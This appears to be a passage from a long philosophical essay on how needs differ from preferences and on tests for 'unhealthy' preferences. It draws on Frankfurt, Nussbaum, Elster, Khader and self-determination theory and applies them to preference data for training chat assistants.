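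Suppose the lung specialist will have two breathless years and die at sixty-five if he goes on smoking, but will have some miserable months and then live well until eighty if he stops. Colton assigns a value of zero to any time after death, so the specialist seems to need to stop, even if no amount of information would make him want to. But this conclusion depends on how the value of his days is measured, which Colton deliberately leaves open. If a day is good to the extent that he gets what he wants, a day with cigarettes might score so much higher than a day without them that the total favours smoking. Colton's test therefore separates interests from preferences only if the measure of welfare is already independent of preferences.

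McLeod and colleagues avoid this dependence by reversing the order of explanation and defining harm through needs. On their definition, an agent harms a living thing by damaging it, or by creating or prolonging conditions around it, in ways that interfere with its powers to meet its needs. A jaguar in a well-run zoo probably eats meat more regularly than a wild one, but captivity still harms it because it can't hunt. For people, they add the powers to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life, which they take from the political philosopher John Rawls. This account requires no prior measure of how well a life is going, but it does require some other way to tell which powers count. Biology largely settles that for the jaguar and shows that the specialist's lungs count, but it helps much less in deciding whether a woman needs to make peace with her sister.

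### Needs when the outcome is uncertain

Advice mostly changes the probability of harm and rarely makes harm certain or impossible, so Colton extends his test to cover probabilities. For example, if random atomic decay has a 70% chance of setting off a bomb soon, a person needs to stay away from it even though she might walk past unhurt. Colton replaces the value of a stretch of life with its expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. For something in the future to count as a need, it must already be highly probable that having it when the time comes would make the relevant difference to these expected values.

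This test works for the bomb but seems to fail when the danger is smaller. Suppose that each day of the coming year is worth 7 to the woman if she and her sister are on speaking terms and 4 if they aren't, and that 6 is again the lowest satisfactory value. Answer A leaves a 30% chance of a year-long rift, and answer B a 10% chance. The expected value of a day is 6.1 after A and 6.7 after B. Both are satisfactory, so on Colton's test she doesn't need B, even though A triples her risk of a bad year. By the same reasoning, a happy driver wouldn't need a seatbelt, which is one of the precautions Colton set out to include. One could repair the test by averaging how far each outcome falls below the satisfactory level. A day during the rift falls 2 short, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 after A and 0.2 after B, and she would need B.

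Ignorance raises a further difficulty. A man drinks one of two cups of water and then learns that one contained a deadly poison. He thinks he needs an antidote, but if he drank from the clean cup, he is in no danger. Colton concludes that the man has only an instrumental need, because his goal is to improve his odds given what he knows. An assistant that has heard only one side of the quarrel is in a similar position. It can often identify a sensible precaution, but much less often what the woman categorically needs.

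### Where harm begins

All these numbers depended on setting the satisfactory level at 6, and philosophers disagree about where it should be. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1958 that people need what they require to flourish. David Miller sets the level at a minimally decent life by the norms of a person's own society. Garrett Thomson, in *Needs* (1987), counts something as a need only if lacking it causes serious harm. Colton reads this as excluding impairments that would eventually heal on their own, and objects that people often need relief from pains that would pass anyway.

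Colton proposes that the level is a life that is going well, in the everyday sense. When a friend is not quite doing well, people ask what she is missing, and they stop asking once she is doing well. It also sounds reasonable that everyone needs a good life, and dubious that anyone needs a wonderful one. This seems fairly good evidence about how English speakers use the word "need", but it doesn't establish that anything morally important happens at that level. Colton builds his test so that readers can substitute another level if they prefer.

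Fletcher uses the example of a man he calls Flourishing Felipe to argue against a low fixed level. Felipe has a very good life until he catches an illness. Without a transplant, he would survive and could still run his own life, but he would have long periods of moderate pain, enjoy life less and be less able to pursue his projects. Felipe seems right to say that he needs the transplant, but a level set at survival or basic agency implies that he doesn't. Colton's higher level easily avoids this problem, because the long periods of pain would themselves be unsatisfactory.

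Fletcher finds it more plausible that a person needs whatever keeps her from falling below her present level of well-being. That works for Felipe, but it wrongly implies that someone who has been hungry for years, and will stay just as hungry, doesn't need food, because she isn't about to fall below her present level. In *Necessity and Desire* (1984), Harry Frankfurt handles such cases by arguing that harm accumulates even when a bad condition never changes, so a person needs whatever would end the condition.

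The level may also change as a society does. Few people a century ago would have said they needed a refrigerator, and nobody needed the internet. Miller argues that what a decent life requires differs between societies but is still a matter of fact in each, in reply to a sceptic who might infer that a need is only a desire other people have come to expect. Food is a need everywhere, and literacy is a need in any technologically advanced society. This seems right about literacy, because someone who can't read a contract or a medicine label is at a real disadvantage where everyone else can.

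How often needs come up in ordinary conversation depends on whether they are defined as what a person requires to survive or to live a good life. If the standard is survival, almost nothing a chat assistant says about the quarrel affects a need. If the standard is a good life, losing a sister may well affect one. The higher standard therefore covers more of a person's interests, but people disagree more about whether a life is good than about whether it is in danger.

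### Interests beneath desires

Van Hooft, reviewing *The Philosophy of Need*, explains that Thomson also distinguishes a desire from the interest that motivates it. Everyone has an interest in food, but whether a person wants rice or bread depends on where they live and what is available. Desires change easily, but the interests that motivate them persist and explain why the desires change as they do. A person may therefore get exactly what they want without serving the interest that motivated the desire.

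This lets us criticise a desire without appealing to somebody else's ideals. The woman in the quarrel wants to read that she was right, perhaps because she has an interest in being respected by people who matter to her. A chat assistant's agreement gives her the sentence she wanted but not her family's respect, so the desire is a poor one by the standard of her own interest. This criticism requires only that she really has the interest and that agreement doesn't serve it, whereas Railton's account requires that she would want something different after learning more facts.

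It is hard to identify the interest behind a desire. Her wish to hear that she was right would also fit an interest in fairness, in peace of mind or in ending the conversation, and answer A serves some of these interests well. Satisfying a desire can also serve one interest and harm another. Smoking, for example, may calm the specialist while it ruins his lungs, and someone then has to weigh the two interests.

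Thomson treats needs as interests that a person can't escape, and a fundamental need as one that must be met to avoid serious harm. An addict's craving doesn't count as a need for Thomson, because it rests on a desire that the addict would be better off without. This reasoning may be circular, since a theory of interests is supposed to explain what "better off" means. Thomson responds by looking for the interests that motivate the craving. That helps if those interests are easier to identify than the person's good as a whole, as interests in food and sleep may be.

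In *Necessity and Desire*, Frankfurt divides needs by how they depend on desires. Someone who wants to paint the fence blue needs blue paint, but he could stop wanting a blue fence, so Frankfurt calls this a free volitional need. An addict's need for the drug is a constrained volitional need, because it comes from a desire he can't get rid of. A sick person's need for medicine is non-volitional, because it doesn't depend on what the person desires.

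Frankfurt holds that going without causes harm only in the addict's case and the sick person's case, and that only these needs have the moral force people usually attach to the word "need". By this classification, a heavy smoker may need cigarettes as well as working lungs, because withdrawal is miserable. A developer therefore can't assume that whatever a user needs is healthy. Under Colton's test, the smoker usually wouldn't need the next cigarette, because the test also counts the later damage.

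Reader reports in *A Philosophy of Need* that Wiggins objected to philosophers who treat prudence as maximizing preference satisfaction. Wiggins replied that a sensible person keeps asking what to prefer and what someone like her vitally needs. A rater comparing two answers could ask this too, but her choice between them doesn't show whether she did.

### The monument

T. M. Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975) is the classic argument that how much a person needs something can differ from how strongly she prefers it. Scanlon imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He denies that the man has a stronger claim to other people's help with the monument than with getting enough to eat, as he would if the strength of his preferences determined the strength of his claims.

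Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims "subjective" if it depends only on the preferences of those concerned, and "objective" otherwise. Subjective standards give results about urgency that most people find clearly wrong, so people seem to use objective ones. But he finds the reasons for using objective standards inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular, for example, if food counted as urgent because others ought to help provide it, and its urgency were then used to explain why they ought to help.

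Scanlon's example is about what the man can ask of others, who have to give up something to help him. It doesn't follow that a full stomach would be better for him than the monument. Suppose he asks a chat assistant how to cut stone. Helping him takes almost nothing from anybody, so the usual reason for ranking claims by urgency is absent. The assistant might reasonably mention that he seems underfed, but Scanlon gives it no reason to talk only about food. Frankfurt is also interested in the moral force of needs, and there too, what others owe a person is a separate question from what would be best for her.

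### Three lists

Developers can't work out what people need from a definition of needs alone. Several philosophers and social scientists have drawn up lists of needs, and three of the best known have quite different starting points.

David Braybrooke, in *Meeting Needs* (1987), asks what people must have to be able to take on four social roles. He also compares existing lists of needs and keeps many of the items they share. Len Doyal and Ian Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), ask what anyone requires to take part in any form of life without impairment. They find two basic needs, physical health and the mental competence to deliberate and choose, which they call autonomy. They then use social science to identify the more specific things that support these two. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), lists the capabilities, or things people are really able to do or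 be, that a life worthy of human dignity requires. She hopes that people with different religions and philosophies could accept the list as a basis for politics.

| | Starting point | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Braybrooke | The roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker | A life-supporting environment; food, water, exercise and rest; companionship; education; social acceptance and recognition; sexual activity; recreation; freedom from harassment and constant fear |
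| Doyal and Gough | Unimpaired participation in any form of life | Health and autonomy, supported by food and clean water, housing, safe work and surroundings, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, physical and economic security, education, safe birth control and child-bearing |
| Nussbaum | A life worthy of human dignity | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; control over one's political and material environment |

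All three lists include bodily health, safety, relationships with other people and some education or development of the mind. Braybrooke and Nussbaum include recreation or play, which Doyal and Gough leave out. Only Nussbaum includes a relationship with animals, plants and nature. Doyal and Gough's autonomy corresponds closely to Nussbaum's practical reason. Autonomy isn't on Braybrooke's list, but it is part of his method, because he wants people to have a genuine choice about taking on his four roles.

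The overlap is some evidence that the shared items are not merely one author's taste. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Braybrooke drew on other people's lists and all three projects were about what a society should secure for its members, not about how to choose between two pieces of advice. The starting points also reflect values that some people don't share. A contented hermit might ask why anything should count as a need because householders and parents require it. Whether going without an item harms people is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have tested it for some of the social items.

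One practical advantage of Nussbaum's use of capabilities is that an assistant could protect what a user is able to do without insisting that she do it. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the person who starves lacks the capability to eat. Similarly, a woman who decides not to call her sister is in a different position from a woman who has nobody to call.

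A need can also have many satisfiers, the particular things that meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of recreation, which one person gets from listening to music and another only from a walk in the mountains. Every list includes something like companionship, but that doesn't mean the woman needs this sister. Close friends might meet the need just as well, or better if the sister is cruel to her. Much of the disagreement between answers A and B is about satisfiers, and people who accept all three lists can still disagree about those.

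### The library and the exercise equipment

James Griffin tested the priority of needs with an example in which a group of scholars can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment. The equipment serves their health, and exercise is itself on Braybrooke's list. The library serves aims peculiar to scholars, so Braybrooke would call any need for it "adventitious", meaning that it arises from a particular project. The scholars know all this and prefer the library. Griffin thinks it would be odd if anyone were obliged to give them the equipment, which they value less, instead of the library.

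Wiggins can partly accommodate this. The scholars could go running, so there are realistic futures in which they stay healthy without the equipment, and they don't strictly need it. Nor would it be a vital need, a term he reserves for needs where the harm would be serious and hard to avoid and hardly any substitute would do, since exercise machines have plenty of substitutes. But Griffin could change the example so that the equipment was the scholars' only way to exercise.

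Colton's test then unexpectedly implies that the scholars may not need the equipment. If they don't get it, they get the library. Suppose they would have some extra back pain, but the work they could do would make their lives better overall. They would then have a worse stretch without the equipment but not a worse life, so they wouldn't need it. This agrees with Griffin, but the concept of need contributed little to the answer, because we already had to know how much the work adds to a scholar's life compared with how much the back pain takes away.

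The case also depends on how bad the neglected condition is. The library looks like the better choice if the scholars are only a little unfit, but Griffin's verdict is much less convincing if several of them are close to a heart attack, however fond they are of books. Needs matter more the further a person is below the satisfactory level, but they don't always outrank other interests. Colton agrees, remarking that people sometimes rationally give up something they need for a larger luxury. Griffin would leave the weighing to the scholars themselves, a view that also bears on whether an AI system may override its users.

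The library is one of many interests that lie above any minimum. Someone with a good life can still gain from learning the cello, reading a better novel or understanding a proof. On Colton's definition, people need only what would make their lives less unsatisfactory. A good life isn't unsatisfactory, so nobody needs to move from a good life to a great one, even though the change could benefit them greatly. McLeod and colleagues accept a similar limit. They think a plant does well simply by having and using its powers to meet its needs. For a conscious being, they think needs are only the core of welfare, and a full theory would probably add elements that depend on the being's own attitudes.

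Much of what people ask a chat assistant falls in this upper region. When a user asks for a birthday speech or a better fingering for a cello passage, the two answers being compared usually leave her needs unchanged, so a reward function that included needs would have to rank them by something else. Informed preferences are an obvious candidate, since a user who has heard both fingerings is a better guide to which one suits her than any list of needs. Where a need is at stake, her preference has less authority, but it can still be a good one. A scholar who gives up exercise for a year to finish a book has put a need second, but few people would call her love of the book unhealthy.

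## What makes a preference unhealthy

People call a smoker's wish for a cigarette unhealthy but not the scholar's preference, although both put something else ahead of a need. This might be because the cigarette does the smoker more harm than good, because she started smoking at fifteen to impress her friends, because she wishes she could stop wanting cigarettes, or because she doesn't know what they do to her lungs.

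Each explanation suggests a test. If a person prefers x to y, her preference might count as unhealthy because of:

- *Effect.* Her life would go worse for her with x than with y.
- *Origin.* She acquired the preference through a process that she neither chose nor controlled.
- *Endorsement.* On reflection, she would rather not have the preference, or would rather not act on it.
- *Information.* The preference depends on a false belief or a missing fact about x or y, and she would lose it if she learned the truth.

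An unhealthy preference is one whose satisfaction harms its holder's interests. The effect test nearly repeats this definition, so no one can apply it without a theory of welfare. The tests of origin, endorsement and information are attractive because they seem not to need such a theory. An interviewer could ask a smoker how she started, whether she would like to stop wanting cigarettes and what she believes smoking does to her lungs, all without defining a good life.

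### Six cases

The smoker in the table below started at fifteen, has known the risks for years and would like to lose the craving. The willing addict is Harry Frankfurt's example. Suppose his drug is ruining his health and he knows it, but he is glad to crave it anyway. The religious faster grew up in her faith, reconsidered it at thirty and kept it, and she fasts strictly enough to weaken herself. The mountaineer took up climbing as an adult and plans an ascent on which one climber in a hundred dies.

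Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a real person, in *Women and Human Development*. At the brick kiln where she worked, women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. The last case is the woman who quarrelled with her sister and prefers answer A, which says she was right.

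A preference that fails a test is unhealthy by that test.

| | Effect | Origin | Endorsement | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker who wants to quit | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Willing addict | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Religious faster | Depends on what the observance adds to her life | Fails, unless reconsidering it at thirty counts | Passes | Passes, unless her faith counts as a factual mistake |
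| Mountaineer | Depends on what the climb is worth to her | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Jayamma, accepting her pay | Fails compared with equal pay, but may pass compared with protesting | Fails | Passes | Depends on whether not knowing one's rights is ignorance of a fact |
| Woman choosing answer A | Unknown | Depends on whether anger distorts her judgement | Unknown | Fails if hearing her sister's side would change her choice |

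The smoker and the willing addict differ only in what they think of their craving, so the endorsement test gives opposite results for them. Both pass the information test because they know the facts, even though they are damaging their health.

Whether the mountaineer's preference is unhealthy depends entirely on the effect test. If she could otherwise expect to live another forty years, a 1% risk of death shortens her life expectancy by 0.4 years, or about five months. Whether the climb is worth that loss is a question about welfare, and we can't answer it from her training and careful planning.

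Jayamma's case depends on what else she could have done. Equal pay would be better for her than low pay, but if protesting would only have lost her the job, keeping quiet was her better option. In the sister case, we can't settle any of the four verdicts from the record of comparisons.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable as his model of an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to restricted options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he argued that such preferences are not autonomous, because they come from a causal process that the person doesn't control or notice. He therefore thought they were a bad basis for social decisions.

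Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those changed by learning or by deliberate training. People who learn from experience seldom change back, whereas someone with adaptive preferences may favour the city while living there and the country after moving. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less has chosen the change, so Elster did not count it as adaptive. Checking whether a preference reverses can help to identify adaptation in practice. Suppose a woman's sister stops answering the phone, and after some months the woman says that they never had much in common. If the sister then rings and the woman is delighted, her indifference was probably adaptive.

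Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that critics of adaptive preferences, including Elster and Nussbaum, fail to distinguish between several kinds of psychological change. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes makes a factual error when he concludes that the grapes would taste bad to anybody because he can't reach them. But a man can get over a former lover without believing anything false about her. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that wanting what one can't get reliably makes people miserable. He thinks it is usually wise, since it spares people disappointment and anxiety and frees them to pursue things they can get.

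A resigned person, by contrast, still wants the thing, but she has learned from experience that nothing she does will help, or other people have taught her that her wishes don't matter. Breakey also describes people who talk themselves into disliking something by dwelling on its defects. He suspects this explains why the preferences in Elster's examples reverse so quickly, since the old desire was there all along. Someone who has got over a desire may make the same choices as someone who has given up hope or talked herself into disgust, but only the first is likely to be content.

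Breakey draws on the happiness researcher Ruut Veenhoven, who holds that needs, unlike wants, do not adjust to every condition and so show how far people can adapt. If people who lose all control over their lives become helpless and passive instead of content, that is some evidence that they need some control, whatever they say they want.

Elster did not explain very clearly why adaptation undermines autonomy while deliberate self-training doesn't. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, proposes that the problem is covert influence, where the true explanation of a preference holds only while the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he realized he does so because he can't reach them. A Stoic who trains himself not to want wealth knows what he is doing and why. Colburn allows that the Stoic might even hire an expert to change his desires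 covertly, provided the decision was his own. To apply this version of the origin test, one could tell the woman that she may be disparaging her sister because the phone has stopped ringing, and see whether her indifference lasts.

Even a clearly bad origin doesn't make a preference bad for its holder. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis for years because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she is free of them but still loves the game, and would feel a real loss if someone stopped her playing. Her preference fails the origin test, yet satisfying it is plainly good for her. The reverse can also happen. The mountaineer came to climbing freely, but it may still be a mistake.

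Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that whether a preference is adaptive does not in itself affect how much it should count. That seems right about Amy. But a preference's origin can still affect how good it is as evidence. Suppose half of all grapes are sour. If a fox calls every bunch he can't reach sour, his saying so leaves the chance that a bunch is sour at 50%. If he has tasted the grapes and judges correctly nine times in ten, the same remark raises the chance to 90%. Similarly, an adaptive preference need not be bad for the person who has it, but it is weak evidence of what is good for her. A developer who trains on comparisons uses them as evidence, so for that purpose the origins of the preferences behind them matter.

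### Jayamma and the list

Nussbaum agrees that adjusting to reality is not wrong in itself. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off for it, and she herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Jayamma also adjusted to what she could get, but Nussbaum thinks her case differs because of what she stopped wanting. People have a right to expect fair treatment at work, but not to be able to fly. Nussbaum uses her list of central capabilities to decide which things people have a right to expect.

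Nussbaum argues that we should judge a preference by its content as well as its history. Her example is Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in the Indian city of Ahmedabad, who made films of poor women doing new and brave things. Other women gained confidence from watching them, which most people would call progress. If the films had instead persuaded women to hide indoors all day, nobody would say that their true preferences had emerged. Violent pornography also teaches viewers attitudes about themselves, and it changes what people want in much the same way as Datania's films. Anyone who welcomes one change and regrets the other must therefore be relying on a view about what is worth wanting.

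Nussbaum's clearest case is a group of severely malnourished women she talked with in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protected their food from flies, washed more often and demanded clean water and a health visitor from the local government. Nussbaum gives weight to their being happy with the improvements and unwilling to go back. The conclusion that their earlier acceptance was unhealthy hardly depends on her list of capabilities, because malnutrition is a harm on any plausible theory of well-being and the women's own later judgement supports the same conclusion.

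Nussbaum's rule is that social choice should ignore a habituated preference against an item on her list of central capabilities, but count an equally habituated preference for it. The rule is meant for choosing constitutional guarantees, and it protects what people are able to do while leaving them free not to do it. Even so, Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, says that this approach avoids paternalism only "to some extent", because the list's idea of choice emphasizes critical reasoning in a way that many lives do not reflect. A developer who used the rule in a reward model would go further than Nussbaum does, by discounting users' wishes about their own quarrels and meals.

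In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) interprets Nussbaum's examples as implying that a preference is adaptive when deprivation has left a person unable to value something on Nussbaum's list as she should. By this definition, the religious faster's preference isn't adaptive if she values nourishment and gives it up for something she values more, but the preference of a woman who thinks being well nourished has no value is adaptive, however carefully she has thought about it.

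Terlazzo objects that the definition provides only one of two important kinds of respect. A state shows what she calls primary recognition respect when it lets people live by their own convictions, and Nussbaum's approach does this. Secondary recognition respect also requires the state to treat people as authorities on their own good. A state that declares a woman's deepest convictions incompatible with a fully human life doesn't do that, even if it never interferes with her.

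The definition also treats people unequally. Suppose two women, one who grew up without a school and one who attended a good one, both conclude after long reflection that girls should not go to school. If a preference is adaptive only when deprivation caused it, the second woman's view counts as her own. The first woman's view remains adaptive until she changes it, even if she has since studied at a university and thought the question through again. As Terlazzo says, this adds insult to the injury of her deprived childhood. The objection is strong, and it applies to any test that rejects a preference for its bad origin and forbidden content and leaves the person no way to make it her own.

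### Hard choices and unfamiliar lives

The philosopher Serene Khader also judges preferences partly by their content. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and if scrutinizing it and experiencing better conditions might persuade her to change it. The first woman in the schooling example could show that her view isn't adaptive, because she has lived in better conditions and kept it. Khader thinks a vague and minimal idea of flourishing is enough, and is more concerned with how outsiders misapply it.

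Khader calls one of these mistakes "psychologizing the structural". As a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, outsiders assume that people want what they choose, when those people may only be making the best of a bad situation. For example, someone who talks to a chat assistant about her troubles at two in the morning may seem to prefer software to friends, but she may be doing it because none of her friends are awake.

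Khader also warns against mistaking a trade-off for distorted values. A mother who skips meals so her children can eat still thinks her own hunger matters, but she doesn't have enough food for everyone. Outsiders can also mistake a different way of flourishing for a lack of it, as a sociable visitor might when he pities a nun in a silent order. Both mistakes would be easy to make when comparing AI answers, because the people who write raters' instructions usually know nothing about a particular user's budget, family or religion.

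Khader worries that a policy of satisfying preferences would oblige governments to fulfil wants that bad circumstances have deformed. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) replies that this misunderstands what a preference is. Preferring one thing to another means ranking it higher, and someone who puts up with the only option available isn't ranking it above anything. Jayamma would presumably have taken the men's wage for the same work if the kiln had offered it. In that case she never preferred low pay, and on a theory that identifies her good with her preferences, she can count as badly off because she wasn't getting what she preferred.

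Baber's answer seems right about the wages. Nussbaum could reply that Jayamma lacked even the sense that anyone was wronging her, but a person can want more money without believing that she has a right to it. The answer is less convincing for someone who would turn down the better option. If the women in Andhra Pradesh had refused a health visitor because they thought they were well, they would have had a real preference based on a mistake.

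Baber's point applies directly to training data. The woman who chooses A over B may want neither. Perhaps she would much rather spend an evening with an old friend who knows the whole family. In that case, she chose A as the better of two poor options, as Jayamma did when she stayed silent, and it would be wrong to conclude that she likes flattery.

### Wanting not to want

The endorsement test lets a person judge her own preferences, so it seems to leave the least room for anyone else's ideals. It comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire for something like a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt was mainly interested in second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves a person to act. Rostbøll explains that this distinction lets us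 say that an addict wants a drug and also doesn't want to want it. Whether such a wish has any effect is an empirical question, which Heyman (2017) approaches by asking whether smokers and heroin addicts regulate their cravings.

Frankfurt compared three addicts. In passages that Pomona College reproduces, the unwilling addict can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The "wanton" may have conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which of them wins. The willing addict approves of his craving, and Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* adds that if the craving faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back. In Scanlon's summary, the willing addict acts freely when he takes the drug but lacks free will, since it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on.

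Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, and it makes sense to distinguish the willing addict from the unwilling one for that purpose. The distinction is a poor test of harm, because the drug damages both men's bodies in the same way. A person's endorsement of a preference shows at most that the preference is really their own.

The test can't classify the wanton's preferences, and many people who compare two chat answers may be in his position. They pick the more soothing answer in a few seconds and have no view on whether they want to prefer soothing answers. A developer could ask them, but they might invent a view on the spot or give the one that sounds more admirable.

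Second-order preferences can also be adaptive or imposed by other people. Imagine that one of Jayamma's fellow workers does want the men's wage, but has learned from childhood that a good wife doesn't think about money, so she is ashamed of wanting it and wishes she didn't. Her desire for fair pay then fails the endorsement test because of the shame she was taught. Marilyn Friedman, one of Frankfurt's critics, objected in 1986 that a person's higher-order attitudes may be no more her own than the desires they are about, since both may come from her upbringing.

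Asking whether the worker approves of her shame, and then whether she approves of that approval, has no obvious stopping point. Frankfurt later suggested stopping where a person is satisfied with her attitudes and has no interest in changing them. That doesn't help, because successful adaptation produces this kind of satisfaction. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife, Mrinal, looks back on years of neglect and says it rarely occurred to her that there was any pain in it.

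According to Breakey, the philosopher Donald Bruckner calls an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Amy would endorse her love of tennis, but Mrinal might well have endorsed her low expectations too during the years of neglect. Terlazzo therefore proposes that a preference is adaptive if the person would be highly unlikely to want it after careful reflection in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's then serve as rough guides to what may be stopping people from reconsidering. If someone still holds a conviction after reconsidering it, the conviction counts as their own, even if it conflicts with the list.

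This is probably the fairest way to use endorsement, because it gives people better options first and then takes their answer seriously. Someone still has to decide which circumstances are better, but a developer can defend "she isn't hungry, frightened or alone" more easily than a complete picture of the good life. A preference that passes this test may still be harmful, since the willing addict might approve of his craving even in the best circumstances anyone could arrange.

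### Preferences that harm other people

Harsanyi's reason for excluding sadism, envy and malice from the preferences that social policy should satisfy differed from his reason for correcting mistaken preferences. He thought utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill and sympathy, which make everyone a member of one moral community. In his view, a malicious person remains a member, but the community should disregard the hostile part of his personality when it decides what to promote.

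This reasoning does not imply that malice is bad for the malicious person. Harsanyi also held that a person's own preferences are the ultimate standard of what is good for them. Under his principles, a well-informed, clear-headed man who enjoys his neighbour's bankruptcy can benefit from it, but his enjoyment gets no weight in social policy. Nussbaum takes this as a sign that Harsanyi fundamentally cared more about respect for persons as equals than about satisfying preferences.

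Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write a message that will humiliate her sister in front of the family. The assistant may have good reason to refuse for the sister's sake, and the message may also be bad for the woman if she will later regret it. A reward model trained to give the message a low score would get the right result, but the score wouldn't show whether the message was bad for the woman, her sister, or both. If the developer then used the score to measure the woman's welfare, it would be wrong whenever her interests and her sister's conflict.

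### What the word "unhealthy" adds

In ordinary use, calling a preference "unhealthy" means more than that satisfying it is against the person's interest. People use the word for preferences that persist, do repeated damage and remain after correction, like the smoker's. They seldom use it for a single mistake. Lonnie's wish for milk was against his interest, but it lasted only an afternoon and one fact could have changed it. This distinction could be useful to a developer, because supplying information helps Lonnie but does very little for the smoker.

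The word also suggests a diagnosis, as though an expert could find what is wrong with a preference the way a doctor finds an infection. Richard Brandt's test of repeatedly exposing a desire to the facts is similar. He called it "cognitive psychotherapy" and described it as value-free. He thought it would remove desires that rest on false beliefs or untypical examples, and attitudes people absorb from their culture without relevant experience, such as an aversion to collecting garbage or to marrying someone of another race. He also expected it to weaken desires that early deprivation has exaggerated. His example is a wealthy man who grew up poor during the Depression and still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread, to his family's distress.

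Nussbaum replies that nobody can tell when a desire for money is exaggerated without a view about how much money it is reasonable to want. She adds that a child untaught by any culture might feel no disdain for garbage collectors, but might also feel no aversion to cruelty and no love of free speech. A therapy that removed whatever culture had taught would remove the aversion to cruelty and the love of free speech along with the disdain. Brandt kept the attitudes he admired and treated the others as symptoms. Elsewhere he judged suicide for love irrational because the disappointed lover could probably find someone else he liked as much. Nussbaum calls this a moral position "masquerading as value-free science".

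Psychiatry has an example of the same danger. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Its 1980 manual still contained a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their homosexual desires and wanted to change them, which the association dropped in 1987. That diagnosis was in effect an endorsement test, since it applied only to people who didn't endorse their own desires. In many cases, they wanted to change because of other people's contempt.

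Medical language also places the fault inside the person. If Jayamma's preference is unhealthy, it seems natural to change her, whereas Baber and Khader would look first at the wages. Terlazzo wants to blame the circumstances that gave people no room to reconsider, rather than the people. A developer who describes lonely users' attachment to a chat assistant as unhealthy may similarly try to correct the attachment and overlook the loneliness.

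Words like "healthy" and "unhealthy" still fit when the subject is dehydration or damaged lungs. They mislead when they make judgements about pride, religion or ambition seem as certain as medical ones. Calling the woman's wish to hear that she was right "unhealthy" suggests that something is wrong with her. The claim that answer A is against her interest is instead a prediction about how her next few months will go, and it can turn out to be false.

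## Psychological tests of whether needs and wants differ

If a need is more than a strong want, people should benefit from having it met even when they don't care about it, and they should sometimes gain nothing from getting something they want very much. Psychologists can test both predictions. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister doesn't care much about close relationships. If people need such relationships, she will still do worse without them, whereas if most people merely want them, losing her sister should do her very little harm.

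### Three proposed needs

Most of the tests come from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, propose three innate psychological needs:

- *Competence* is feeling effective in what one does.
- *Relatedness* is feeling close to other people and cared for by them.
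- *Autonomy* is acting willingly and not under pressure.

A person can act autonomously in this sense while relying on others, as when a woman asks her mother what to do and gladly follows the advice. Someone who decides everything alone because she would be ashamed to ask for advice is not acting autonomously.

Deci and Ryan identify psychological needs by their effects. People should do well when conditions let them satisfy a need and badly when conditions prevent it, just as plants flourish with water and deteriorate without it. This test excludes many of the "needs" that the psychologist Henry Murray listed in 1938, such as dominance, acquisition and self-abasement, which motivate people but which many people can leave unsatisfied and stay healthy. Deci and Ryan claim that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness to develop well, whether or not they value them, and that having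 plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another.

A single contented hermit could refute this claim, unless its defenders replied that he can't really be flourishing, which would make the claim impossible to refute. The following studies test the weaker claim that people do better on average when they satisfy these needs.

The theory also implies that needs may not show up in what people choose. Deci and Ryan describe a man who loses himself in playing a piece of music at a keyboard. He would not enjoy it if someone forced him to play or if he couldn't master the notes, but he is playing for the music, not to feel competent. A hungry person looks harder for food, but someone whose psychological need goes unmet for long enough may stop trying to meet it and settle for a substitute. If that is right, choices reveal least about the needs of people who have gone without for longest. For example,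 a lonely user might prefer answers that help him avoid company.

### People who care less about a need

*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the benefit of meeting a need depends on how much a person cares about it. In the first study, 324 Chinese school pupils and 359 Belgian psychology students rated how autonomous, competent and close to others they felt, and how important each of these was to them. They also completed questionnaires on self-esteem and depression, which served as the measure of well-being.

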